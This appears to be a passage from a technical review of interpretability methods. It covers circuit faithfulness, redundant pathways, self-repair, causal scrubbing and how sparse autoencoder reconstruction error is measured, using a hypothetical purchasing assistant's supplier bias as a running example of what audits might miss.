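Averaging B over a wider set of inputs helps only a little when the exceptions are rare. If B is 1 on 90% of the wider set, its average is 0.9 and the faithfulness of {A} falls to 0.9, which most researchers would accept. Ablating B to zero reduces the faithfulness to 0, but zero ablation also lowers the faithfulness of circuits that omit components which only supply a harmless fixed offset.

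Wang and colleagues dealt with one case of this problem. Every Mary and John sentence repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is duplicated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. Other things stayed constant, including the grammar of the templates and the fact that the right name occurs only once. When they added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, the network preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% normally. The heads that suppress repeated names now attended to both names, and the circuit analysis does not cover what those heads do in that case.

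### Noising, denoising and the three gates

Chen and colleagues explain why automatic circuit searches keep missing parts of OR gates. A search compares a clean run, such as one on the ordinary Mary and John sentence, with a corrupted run on a slightly altered sentence that has a different answer. Noising starts from the clean run and replaces activations with corrupted ones. If replacing a connection's activation changes the output, the connection belongs in the circuit. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores clean activations.

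Whether the search uses noising or denoising determines which gate inputs it can find. Noising either input of an AND gate switches the gate off, so noising finds both inputs. Denoising one input does nothing while the other is still corrupted. Noising one input of an OR gate has no effect because the other keeps the gate on, but denoising either input turns the gate on. Each input to an ADDER gate contributes separately, so noising and denoising each find both inputs.

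Most search methods use noising, so they find complete AND and ADDER gates but incomplete OR gates. ACDC tests connections one after another and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. Once it has removed one input to an OR gate, the other becomes essential, so the search order determines which input it keeps. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep, and its starting values determine which input it retains. EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients while all the others are intact, so it finds neither input. Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions on a one-layer transformer with two heads. If x is the number of active heads, max(0, x − 1) acts as an AND gate, and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) acts as an OR gate.

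Their remedy is to run both searches and combine the results. Connections that only noising finds are AND inputs, those that only denoising finds are OR inputs, and those that both find are ADDER inputs. They tested the method in GPT-2 small, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, on three tasks: the Mary and John sentences, completing a date with a later year, and matching a pronoun to its subject ("Many girls insulted themselves"). Removing a combined circuit damaged the network more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful.

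They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of circuits. If a search picks OR inputs arbitrarily, different runs should return different circuits. For the Mary and John sentences, pairs of noising circuits differed more than pairs of combined circuits. With 1,000 connections, they differed by an average of about 22 more connections for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning. With 5,000 connections, the gaps were 127, 14.5 and about 510, though the Edge Pruning figure varied by roughly 165 either way. A circuit that changes from run to run may therefore omit alternatives.

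The gates are also consistent with the roles of the heads in the original circuit. AND gates mostly combine heads with different roles, while the inputs to an OR gate nearly always have the same role. For example, several induction heads, which detect repeated patterns in the text, feed the same name-suppressing head through an OR gate.

If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER inputs look like AND inputs, so Chen and colleagues assume that the two searches match best when they return equal numbers of connections. They also concede that their contribution is mainly theoretical, since their circuits are no more faithful than existing ones. Their method would also fail on the product example. If B is 1 in both the clean and the corrupted sentences, copying its value in either direction changes nothing, so both searches discard it.

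### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

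"The Hydra Effect" measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the network's preferred token. The total effect is how much ablating the layer lowers that score once later layers have responded. On prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, even though ablation also removes information that later layers use, which should make the total effect at least as large. Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute more, partly making up for the loss. Most other attention layers barely changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less.

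Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head adds 0.5 to the score directly, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, and also tested several other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair.

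The amount of repair varied too much for a single rule to hold, such as "later layers restore 70% of every late head's effect". The same head might have little repair on one token and more than full repair on the next, meaning the network predicted better without it. Some heads had large direct effects that did not predict the effect of ablating them. On average, repair was incomplete, so ablating a repaired head still lowered the score slightly.

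Several mechanisms cause self-repair, and not all of them are backup pathways. One is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to its length. If ablating a head shortens the residual stream, the scale falls to S′, and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head in the last layer, where no later heads or MLPs can respond:

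Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Here logit is the correct token's original score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 after ablation. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. More than half of the head's effect is restored, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

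Another cause is that some components suppress the answer less. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads lower the score of a name that the name movers have already promoted. Without the name movers, these heads attend less to the name and suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablating the name movers to the two negative heads. The backup heads instead attend more to the name once the name movers are gone, and then raise its score. Rushing and Nanda also found small groups of MLP neurons that erase the output of earlier components, and erase less when that output is smaller. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt.

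Researchers do not yet know why networks develop self-repair. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer slightly improves the running prediction. A layer that works this way would correct an error whether it came from an ablation or from an earlier layer.

Self-repair makes the complement score harder to interpret. If performance survives the removal of a circuit, the account may be missing a second mechanism. Performance may also survive because the remaining components suppress the answer less, or because normalisation amplifies their outputs. A researcher can separate these cases by holding later components at their original outputs during the ablation, then releasing them one group at a time. Rushing and Nanda isolated the effect of normalisation this way.

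### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, tests the parts of a network that an explanation omits without first removing the parts it includes. The researcher states which variables matter and which parts of the network hold them. She then runs the network on one input while replacing as much of its internal state as she can under that explanation. For a part that she says holds a variable, she may use its activation from any input on which that variable has the same value. For a part that she says is irrelevant, she uses its activation from a random input. If the explanation is right, the replacements should leave the average output or loss unchanged.

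Suppose A and B both copy a random bit x, the output is A OR B, and the explanation includes only A. Scrubbing replaces B with its value on another input. If x is 1, A keeps the output at 1. If x is 0, the replacement for B is 1 half the time, which turns the output on. The average output rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the test exposes the omitted pathway. Ablating B to zero would not expose it, because A alone would still produce the correct output.

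An Alignment Forum post signed "Erik" compares causal scrubbing with interchange tests. Interchange tests change mapped variables, whereas causal scrubbing makes only changes that leave every mapped variable the same, and checks that the output also stays the same. Causal scrubbing also copies shared components so that each path from the input to the output can run on a different input. It can therefore produce combinations of activations that swaps on the original network can't, and may reject explanations that interchange tests accept. The computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

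Causal scrubbing always passes an explanation in which every detail of every part of the network matters, because such an explanation permits no replacements. That explanation is uninformative for the same reason that the trivial model is, despite its perfect interchange score. Causal scrubbing also compares averages, so an error that raises the output on one input can cancel an error that lowers it on another. Interchange tests avoid this by scoring each input separately.

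Testing one part at a time can mislead under either method. In Erik's example, five units of a network compute redundantly and the majority decides the output. A false explanation that gives the units different jobs passes every interchange test that changes one mapped variable at a time, but fails when the experimenter changes several together. Recent versions of both methods allow experimenters to change several variables at once.

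Whether an explanation should have to include duplicates depends on its purpose. Researchers who want to edit the network need to know about duplicates, since removing one copy of an unwanted mechanism would leave the other running. For describing behaviour on ordinary inputs alone, Erik thinks it is not obvious that a second copy matters. He adds that a very strict test could be harmful if researchers fit an explanation to normal inputs and treat its failure on a new input as a sign that an unusual mechanism is running. If the test forced the explanation to include that mechanism, the explanation would no longer fail on that input, and researchers would lose that warning.

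The purchasing assistant seems to need the stricter test, because an operator who removes its habit of favouring one supplier does not want a backup mechanism to bring the habit back.

### How the choice of ablation changes the result

Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of Pythia-160M by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, its average output, or zero. They looked at the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The normalisation scale fell, amplifying the remaining scores, on about 91% of those tokens with the output from unrelated text, about 99% with the average output, and 100% with zero. For another head, with no later attention or MLP layers to compensate, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's score even though the head had been supporting that token. A researcher using zero ablation might conclude that the head was harmful.

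Ablation may put a network in a state that no input produces. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that activations are seldom zero, so a fall in performance after zero ablation can come from the component's importance or from the unfamiliar state. Replacing an activation with its average is less disruptive, but the average can still be unlike any real activation. They prefer to substitute the component's activation from another example. The experimenter must still choose that example, and in the product case any example from the task would give B a value of 1. Some proofs about small networks avoid the choice by assuming the worst possible values for the omitted parts.

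The normalised scores have another problem because they divide by the gap between the intact and the ablated or corrupted network. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, found that this gap can be small, or even negative, on ordinary exam questions. They took the probability a model gave to the right option and subtracted the average probability it gave to the three wrong ones. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on a corrupted version, while a candidate circuit scored 0.10. The circuit's faithfulness was 2.15, more than twice the supposed maximum of 1. On another question, the model did better on the corrupted version (0.39) than on the original (0.17), and a circuit that did worse than both (0.09) had a faithfulness of 1.32.

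Wu and Barez replace this score with 1 minus the circuit's relative deviation, with a minimum of 0. The first circuit then scores 0 and the second 0.68. The complement score has the same kind of denominator as the old score, so it should be unstable on the same questions.

Wu and Barez's search method also illustrates that a high faithfulness score is weak evidence of completeness. The method builds circuits from a question and nine paraphrases, then keeps the most faithful. On general-knowledge exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections had an average faithfulness of about 0.6. For one Mary and John sentence, they compared the circuits from the different wordings, with 500 connections each, and a circuit for the task as a whole. Only 66 connections appeared in all of them. Wu and Barez take these as evidence of a shared core, which is plausible, but the remaining connections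 could contain alternative routes that no single circuit includes.

### Complement scores in recent work

Hanna and colleagues write that circuits are both necessary and sufficient, and that ablating one therefore destroys performance on its task. But they define a circuit as the smallest faithful subgraph, which, by Chen and colleagues' argument, keeps only one input of each OR gate. The network may still do the task without that subgraph, so necessity has to be tested separately from faithfulness.

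Chang and Bergen (2025) make the same distinction in *Bigram Subnetworks*. A circuit that duplicates another is sufficient but not necessary, while a circuit that performs one essential step is necessary but not sufficient. They searched language models for the weights that produce bigram predictions, which are guesses about the next token based only on the current one. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings reproduced these predictions closely, with a correlation of 0.96 between its token-by-token losses and those of a true bigram model. Ablating such subnetworks drastically reduced the models' general performance.

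Such a subnetwork explains only the crudest part of what the model does, but it would do very well on a complement test of general language ability. The other 99.83% of the weights do the rest, and they depend on the subnetwork, just as one input of an AND gate can't turn on the output without the other. Some of the damage may also come from setting weights to zero. An activation can be replaced with one from another example, but Hanna and colleagues know of no equivalent for weights.

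Arora and colleagues report the strongest combined result on faithfulness and the complement score. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "The secretaries near the cars" continues with "have" or "has". They ranked MLP neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences per task, kept the top ones, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. With about 200 neurons, both scores were close to perfect. Circuits made from the MLPs' outputs instead of their neurons had to be about 100 times larger.

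This is good evidence that the circuit includes most of the neurons that decide between singular and plural in these sentences, but it is not evidence about the whole network. The circuit's nodes are MLP neurons, so its complement contains only the other MLP neurons, and the attention heads run normally in both tests. Wang and colleagues instead ablated heads and left the MLPs running. The MLP neuron tests also use mean ablation on simple templates, which preserves anything that is constant across them, and they score only the choice between two forms of a verb. Arora and colleagues also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, in which they let the reconstruction error count as a node whenever its estimated effect was large enough.

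## Measuring what sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Researchers who build circuits from sparse autoencoder features have good reason to account for reconstruction error, because the network's later layers use the whole activation, including the part the features fail to reconstruct. That part may be noise, or it may include something like the purchasing assistant's habit. Researchers measure it in several ways, and a dictionary that scores nearly perfectly on one measure can score poorly on another.

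### Where the error comes from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, usually at a single layer. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature in a dictionary, which may have thousands or millions of entries, then sets most of the strengths to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining strength z by that feature's direction d and adds the results to a fixed offset:

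Sae(x) = offset + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training lowers the sum of two terms:

‖x − Sae(x)‖² + sparsity penalty

The squared distance trains the SAE to copy activations accurately, and the penalty trains it to use few features. Without the penalty, an SAE could copy every activation exactly and explain nothing, since any 768 independent directions are enough to rebuild the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 small activation. Early designs penalised the sum of the feature strengths, which makes every strength slightly too small, an effect called shrinkage. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest strengths, so they need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of active features per token.

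Each activation is then the sum of what the SAE rebuilds and what it misses:

x = Sae(x) + SaeError(x)

The training objective does not depend on what later layers do with x, so it penalizes two errors of the same length equally, even if only one of them would change the network's answer.

### What the standard measures count

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the error with the spread of the activations around their average x̄:

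FVU = E‖x − Sae(x)‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is the average over tokens. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always returns x̄. Many papers instead report the variance explained, 1 − FVU.

Neither number refers to the network's predictions. To measure the effect on those, a researcher replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and lets the run continue. The added loss is the resulting rise in the network's loss. Papers often normalise it as loss recovered:

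loss recovered = 1 − (loss_recon − loss_original) / (loss_ablated − loss_original)

Here loss_ablated is the loss when the researcher sets the whole activation to zero. Some researchers set it to its average instead, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that scores with different denominators are not comparable.

Pretraining compute recovered is another measure of the damage done by replacing an activation with its reconstruction. It is the fraction of the original training compute the network had used when it first reached the loss it now has with the reconstruction inserted. Suppose a network finishes training with a loss of 3.0, zeroing one layer's activation raises the loss to 12, and inserting the reconstruction raises it to 3.5. Zeroing adds 9 to the loss and the reconstruction adds 0.5, so the loss recovered is 1 − 0.5/9,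 or about 94%. But if the network had already reached a loss of 3.5 after a tenth of its training compute, the pretraining compute recovered is only 10%. Loss recovered is higher because zeroing a layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Pretraining compute recovered is lower because a network's loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the last half point of improvement can take most of the compute.

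In the best-known result of this kind, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) replaced the activation at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million latents (dictionary entries). *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports that the loss rose to that of a model with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Both the model and the SAE are old, so the figure is not an estimate for current dictionaries. Researchers still use this measure, including some who decompose a network's weights instead of its activations.

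All of these loss measures consider only the token that came next in the text. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, recommends KL divergence for this reason. Suppose the original network gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and two wrong tokens 0.5 and 0.1. If the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss on this token doesn't change, but the KL divergence is about 0.64 and the network now favours a different wrong answer. One commenter on Gurnee's post replied that many such differences may be random noise that nobody needs to explain. That is reasonable for a description of a model's skills, but less so if the operator is worried about the wrong answer.

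### Comparing the error with random noise

Gurnee tested whether SAE errors behave like random noise. The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small, dictionaries 32 times as wide as the activation, and two million tokens of text. Gurnee replaced each activation with its reconstruction and, for comparison, with a random point at the same distance from the original. Measured by KL divergence, the reconstructions changed the network's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

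Shrinkage did not explain the gap, because the predictions barely changed when Gurnee kept an activation's direction and only reduced its length to match the reconstruction's. The gap also did not depend on small errors building up across a text, because replacing the activation at a single token still had more than twice the effect of noise in nearly every case. The gap varied widely between tokens. When Gurnee drew 500 random points for one token at a time, many reconstructions did about as much damage as the typical random point, and many others did far more.

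Comparing SAE errors with random ones may be unfair to the SAEs, as Gurnee suspected. If activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary along only 500 of them, a random error puts about half its squared length into dimensions that the network mostly ignores. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) report in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the gap disappeared in two follow-up studies that moved each activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. Gurnee's ratios are therefore better evidence that random noise is unusually harmless than that SAE errors are unusually harmful.

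Another commenter argued that a large effect might be a good sign. Later layers may respond to an activation's components along particular feature directions and filter out small ones, which are mostly interference because many features share the space. A random vector is almost perpendicular to all these directions, so it changes each component only slightly. An SAE that has found the right directions but gets some feature strengths wrong would change a few components by a lot. Gurnee thought the results varied too much between tokens for this to be the full explanation.

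### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues studied what the reconstruction error consists of. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from 300 passages, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these activations and tested them on the rest. Across all the SAEs, regressions predicting the squared length of the error from the activation explained 70% to 95% of its variance. Regressions predicting the error vector itself explained less, from 15% to 72%.

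It may seem odd that a linear function of x can predict what an SAE gets wrong about x. But suppose the dictionary has no feature for some direction d, and the activation has an amount a of it. The error then contains a × d, and a linear map can read off a by projecting x onto d. A missing linear feature should therefore leave an error that is linearly predictable. Engels and colleagues use this to split the activation into three terms:

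x = Sae(x) + LinearError(x) + NonlinearError(x)

LinearError is the regression's prediction, and NonlinearError is the remaining error. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance left unexplained after adding LinearError to the reconstruction.

They then compared dictionaries of different widths, each with about 60 active features per token. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, so the improvement came entirely from the linear part. The total error followed a curve that flattens out. Shi and colleagues give the fit:

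FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

By this formula, an SAE with 16,384 features leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, and one with 64 times as many leaves about 22%. No width would get below 18.6%. Since this floor is higher than the constant nonlinear FVU, some linear error would also remain at any width. Engels and colleagues therefore divide the total into three parts:

- Absent features are those that a larger dictionary would learn. This part shrinks as width increases.
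- Linear error is predictable from the activation, but the fitted curve implies that extra width would not remove it.
- Nonlinear error is not linearly predictable and stays about the same size.

O'Neill and colleagues cite an example of features missing from an SAE. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but its SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

The floor is an extrapolation. Shi and colleagues stress that a constant in a fitted curve does not prove that no method could reduce the error, and at other layers the nonlinear FVU did fall slightly as width increased. Gao and colleagues had already found a similar constant, and suggested that activations contain an unstructured component that no sparse dictionary can represent efficiently. Their control supports this, since widening the dictionary hardly reduced the error on pure Gaussian noise.

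Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear part of the error affects the network's output. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the increase in loss disappeared. Each part removed a share of that increase roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part, so the nonlinear error is not just noise with no effect on the output.

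The two parts differ in other ways. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, in a case where both were about the same size. The FVU was 0.59 for the nonlinear error and 0.54 for the linear error, and features from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher on an automated measure of interpretability. The differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features.

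Searching for the best combination of existing features for each activation, instead of relying on the encoder's choice, reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. Predicting the error from the SAE outputs of earlier parts of the network accounted for up to about 10% of the total FVU. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the remaining error is concentrated on particular contexts.

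A researcher could report a much lower FVU by adding the regression that predicts the linear error to her account, but that regression is a matrix with millions of entries that nobody has interpreted. It is accurate without explaining anything, like the trivial model in causal abstraction.

### One direction that hides the rest

FVU can also make a reconstruction look far better than it is. In many language models, early MLPs write a few extremely large values into the activations at certain tokens, and later attention heads attend to those tokens almost regardless of their content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, these massive activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most.

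A two-number activation is enough to show the problem. Suppose the first number has a variance of 990 and the second a variance of 10. An SAE that copies the first number perfectly and always returns the average for the second has an FVU of 10/1,000. It explains 99% of the variance, although it has lost everything the second number could convey. More generally, if w is PC1's share of the variance:

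FVU_total = w × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU_content

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 the content variance. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost exactly, so its contribution to the total error is close to zero, and the content error is about FVU_total / (1 − w), where w is PC1's share of the variance. In GPT-2, where w is 0.97, a content error of about 14% gives a total error of about 0.4%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported score understates the content error by a factor of about 890, which means that PC1 has about 99.89% of the variance. A content error of 33.0% then gives a total error of about 0.04%, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance but leaves a third of the content variance unexplained.

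Massive activations also distort ablation scores. Many different sets of features can reconstruct PC1, and the TopK objective does not favour one over another, so each training run learns a different set. The features in a set also have components in other directions, which cancel when all the features are active. Ablating one feature upsets this cancellation and raises the loss, even if the feature corresponds to nothing in particular. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the components that point away from PC1, which reproduced 88–100% of the increase in loss. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Researchers often use this kind of ranking to choose features for circuits.

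To address this, they remove PC1 from the activations before training and add it back to the SAE's output afterwards. This reduced the content error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, which would leave about 22% unexplained, but by no more than 4.9% in the other models they tested. Inserting the corrected SAEs damaged the network up to 44% less, but a substantial part of the content was still missing.

How much the problem affects other results depends on the model and procedure. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations occur mainly at the first token, and excluding that token lowers PC1's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% after the same exclusion. Engels and colleagues had left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which protects their measurements against outliers at the start of a text but not elsewhere. For the public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the FVU outside PC1 is about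 2.1 times the total FVU. Other collections reduce the effect by normalising the activations first.

The network depends on massive activations as well as content variance, since removing the weights that produce these activations can severely damage a model. The score is misleading because an almost constant signal makes up nearly all of the variance, so an SAE can score well by copying that signal.

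### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

The part of an activation that an SAE does reconstruct may also be unexplained, if the SAE's features are wrong. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations for which they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. Then they trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data.

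When every true feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 out of 3,200. A feature counted as recovered if the SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on active features left less room for alternative solutions.

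In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. SAEs with similar reconstruction scores can therefore differ greatly in how many features they recover. SAEs tend to miss rare features because those features contribute so little to the squared error. The most common feature in this experiment was active on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about three in a million, so the most common could contribute about 20,000 times as much variance. Learning a feature that represents t in the XOR network, which is active on one input in 10,000, would likewise do little to reduce an SAE's error.

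Artificial data might be harder or easier than a real network's activations, so the researchers also trained deliberately handicapped SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. In others, they froze either the decoder or the encoder at its random values and trained everything else. The handicapped SAEs nearly matched the ordinary ones:

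| Test | Handicapped | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a named concept with single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one property of the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Shi and colleagues agree, but point out that the partly frozen SAEs still learned a good deal because their other parts kept training. They also cite a test on sentences like the Mary and John example in GPT-2 small, where an SAE with a frozen decoder was much worse than ordinary SAEs at controlling which name the network gave. A test of causal control on a specific task can therefore distinguish trained features from random ones when the general scores do not.

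Some of the failure may come from stopping training too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), a conference paper on SAEs for a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, found that the reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, while agreement between the dictionaries of different training runs kept improving for more than 1,000 epochs. A researcher who ends training when the FVU stops falling may have features that depend mostly on the random initialization.

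### Error whose removal improves predictions

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu et al., 2026) describes a case where leaving out part of the activation appears to help. An ordinary SAE works at one layer, but ScopeSAE chooses a layer for each token. It uses the gradient (the direction in which a small change would raise the predicted token's score fastest) to estimate how strongly the prediction depends on the activation at each layer. It then trains one dictionary on the activations it selects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features per token, replacing the selected activations with their reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. ScopeSAE's loss recovered was 1.03, above the metric's supposed maximum of 1.

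To explain this, Zeng and colleagues compared the error with the gradient. The average absolute cosine between the two was 0.0103, lower than the 0.0176 expected for random vectors. The error was therefore almost perpendicular to the direction that matters most for the prediction. This suggests that much of the reconstruction error could be harmless and that FVU overstates the problem by counting it.

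However, the next experiment suggests that the part of the error perpendicular to the gradient does matter. It split the error into parts parallel and perpendicular to the gradient, then added each back to the reconstruction separately. The parallel part lowered the loss by 0.111, while the perpendicular part raised it by 0.330. The gradient describes only very small changes, so an error of realistic size can have a large effect through the network's nonlinear parts even when the gradient predicts none. The two changes also roughly account for the original gap of 0.20, since adding both parts back restores the original activation.

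The KL divergence from the intact network confirms that the reconstruction error affected the network's predictions. On the paper's scale, it was 495 for ScopeSAE and 109 for the TopK SAE. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the decoder to match the network's own predictions, the divergence fell to 98, but the improvement in loss vanished, leaving the loss 0.07 higher than the original network's. They interpret the high divergence as sharper prediction, with more probability on the correct token. That may be right, but the predictions still differ from those of the network being explained. An explanation that predicts better than the network it describes has left out whatever caused the network's mistakes, which for the purchasing assistant could be the habit.

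Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the error hurt predictions in proportion to their size, whereas Zeng and colleagues found a part whose removal helps predictions. The two groups split the error differently and studied different SAEs, so their results don't contradict each other. Neither group found a large part of the error that had no effect on the output.

### Training on a narrower range of text

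A dictionary of fixed size favors common features, so training it on less varied text can reduce the error. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models using 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. They compared these with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google researchers trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every sparsity level tested and recovered more of the loss. Their features also matched specific medical ideas, such as infectious mononucleosis, while many of the general SAE's features responded to words like "often" or "used".

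They repeated the analysis by Engels and colleagues and found that less of the remaining error was linearly predictable. They conclude that the medical SAEs had learned most of the linear features in their field, and that what remained was smaller and mostly nonlinear. The second part of that conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own measurements. They report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs, but this measure is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error, so a higher value should mean that more of the activation is explained by neither the SAE nor the linear prediction.

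A dictionary trained only on medical text can describe what the network does with medical questions, but it would miss a mechanism that responds only to other text. O'Neill and colleagues cite a related result in which SAEs trained on general text had no features for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on conversations did. Likewise, a purchasing assistant's operator would need to include close offers from the favoured supplier in the training text before she could expect a feature for the assistant's habit of favouring it.

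### Why variance is a poor guide to causal relevance

For a small error e, the change in an output score is approximately:

change ≈ g · e = ‖g‖ × ‖e‖ × cos θ

Here g is the gradient of the score, and θ is the angle between the gradient and the error e. Suppose ‖g‖ is 4 and the error has a length of 0.5. If the error points along the gradient, the score changes by about 2, which could easily be enough to switch the purchasing assistant to another supplier. If the error is perpendicular to the gradient, the predicted change is zero. The FVU is the same in both cases because it depends only on the average of ‖e‖². However, ScopeSAE's results show that a perpendicular error can still matter when it is large.

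High-variance directions can also be unimportant. Shi and colleagues describe work by Braun and others on the direction with the most variance at one point in a network. Replacing its value with one from another input had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE devoted 593 features to this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output, instead of the activation alone, used two. The extra 591 features improved the reconstruction score without helping to explain the network's behaviour.

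A component with little of the variance can also have a large effect on a model's output. In an experiment on one of Anthropic's models, which Shi and colleagues summarise, Gurnee and colleagues took the vectors that represent concepts in the network and separated out the component most closely linked to the words the model might later produce. This component had only about 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder, which had more than 90% of the variance, this happened in only 5%. These percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the result comes from a self-published report on a private model, covers one type of task, and has not been independently replicated.

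Suppose the assistant's preference for one supplier lies along a direction that accounts for 0.1% of the activation's variance. An SAE that explains 95% of the variance could miss fifty such preferences, and even one that explains 99.9% could miss this one completely. Lowering the FVU makes this omission less likely only if the preference has a large or frequent effect on the activation. A more direct test is to compare the network's behaviour with the SAE's error included and with it removed. Error nodes make this comparison possible inside an explanation.

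## Replacing parts of the network with the explanation: error nodes and replacement models

A researcher can include the reconstruction error in an explanation as a separate component, called an error node. Error nodes add back whatever the features miss, so the explanation initially matches the network exactly. The researcher can then remove the error nodes to see how much of the behaviour depended on them, or go further and run the network with some of its layers replaced by the explanation.

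### Features and errors in one circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did the first of these for Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at each layer. Every activation equals its reconstruction plus its error, so they could rewrite the network as a graph of features and errors at particular tokens without changing what it computes. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

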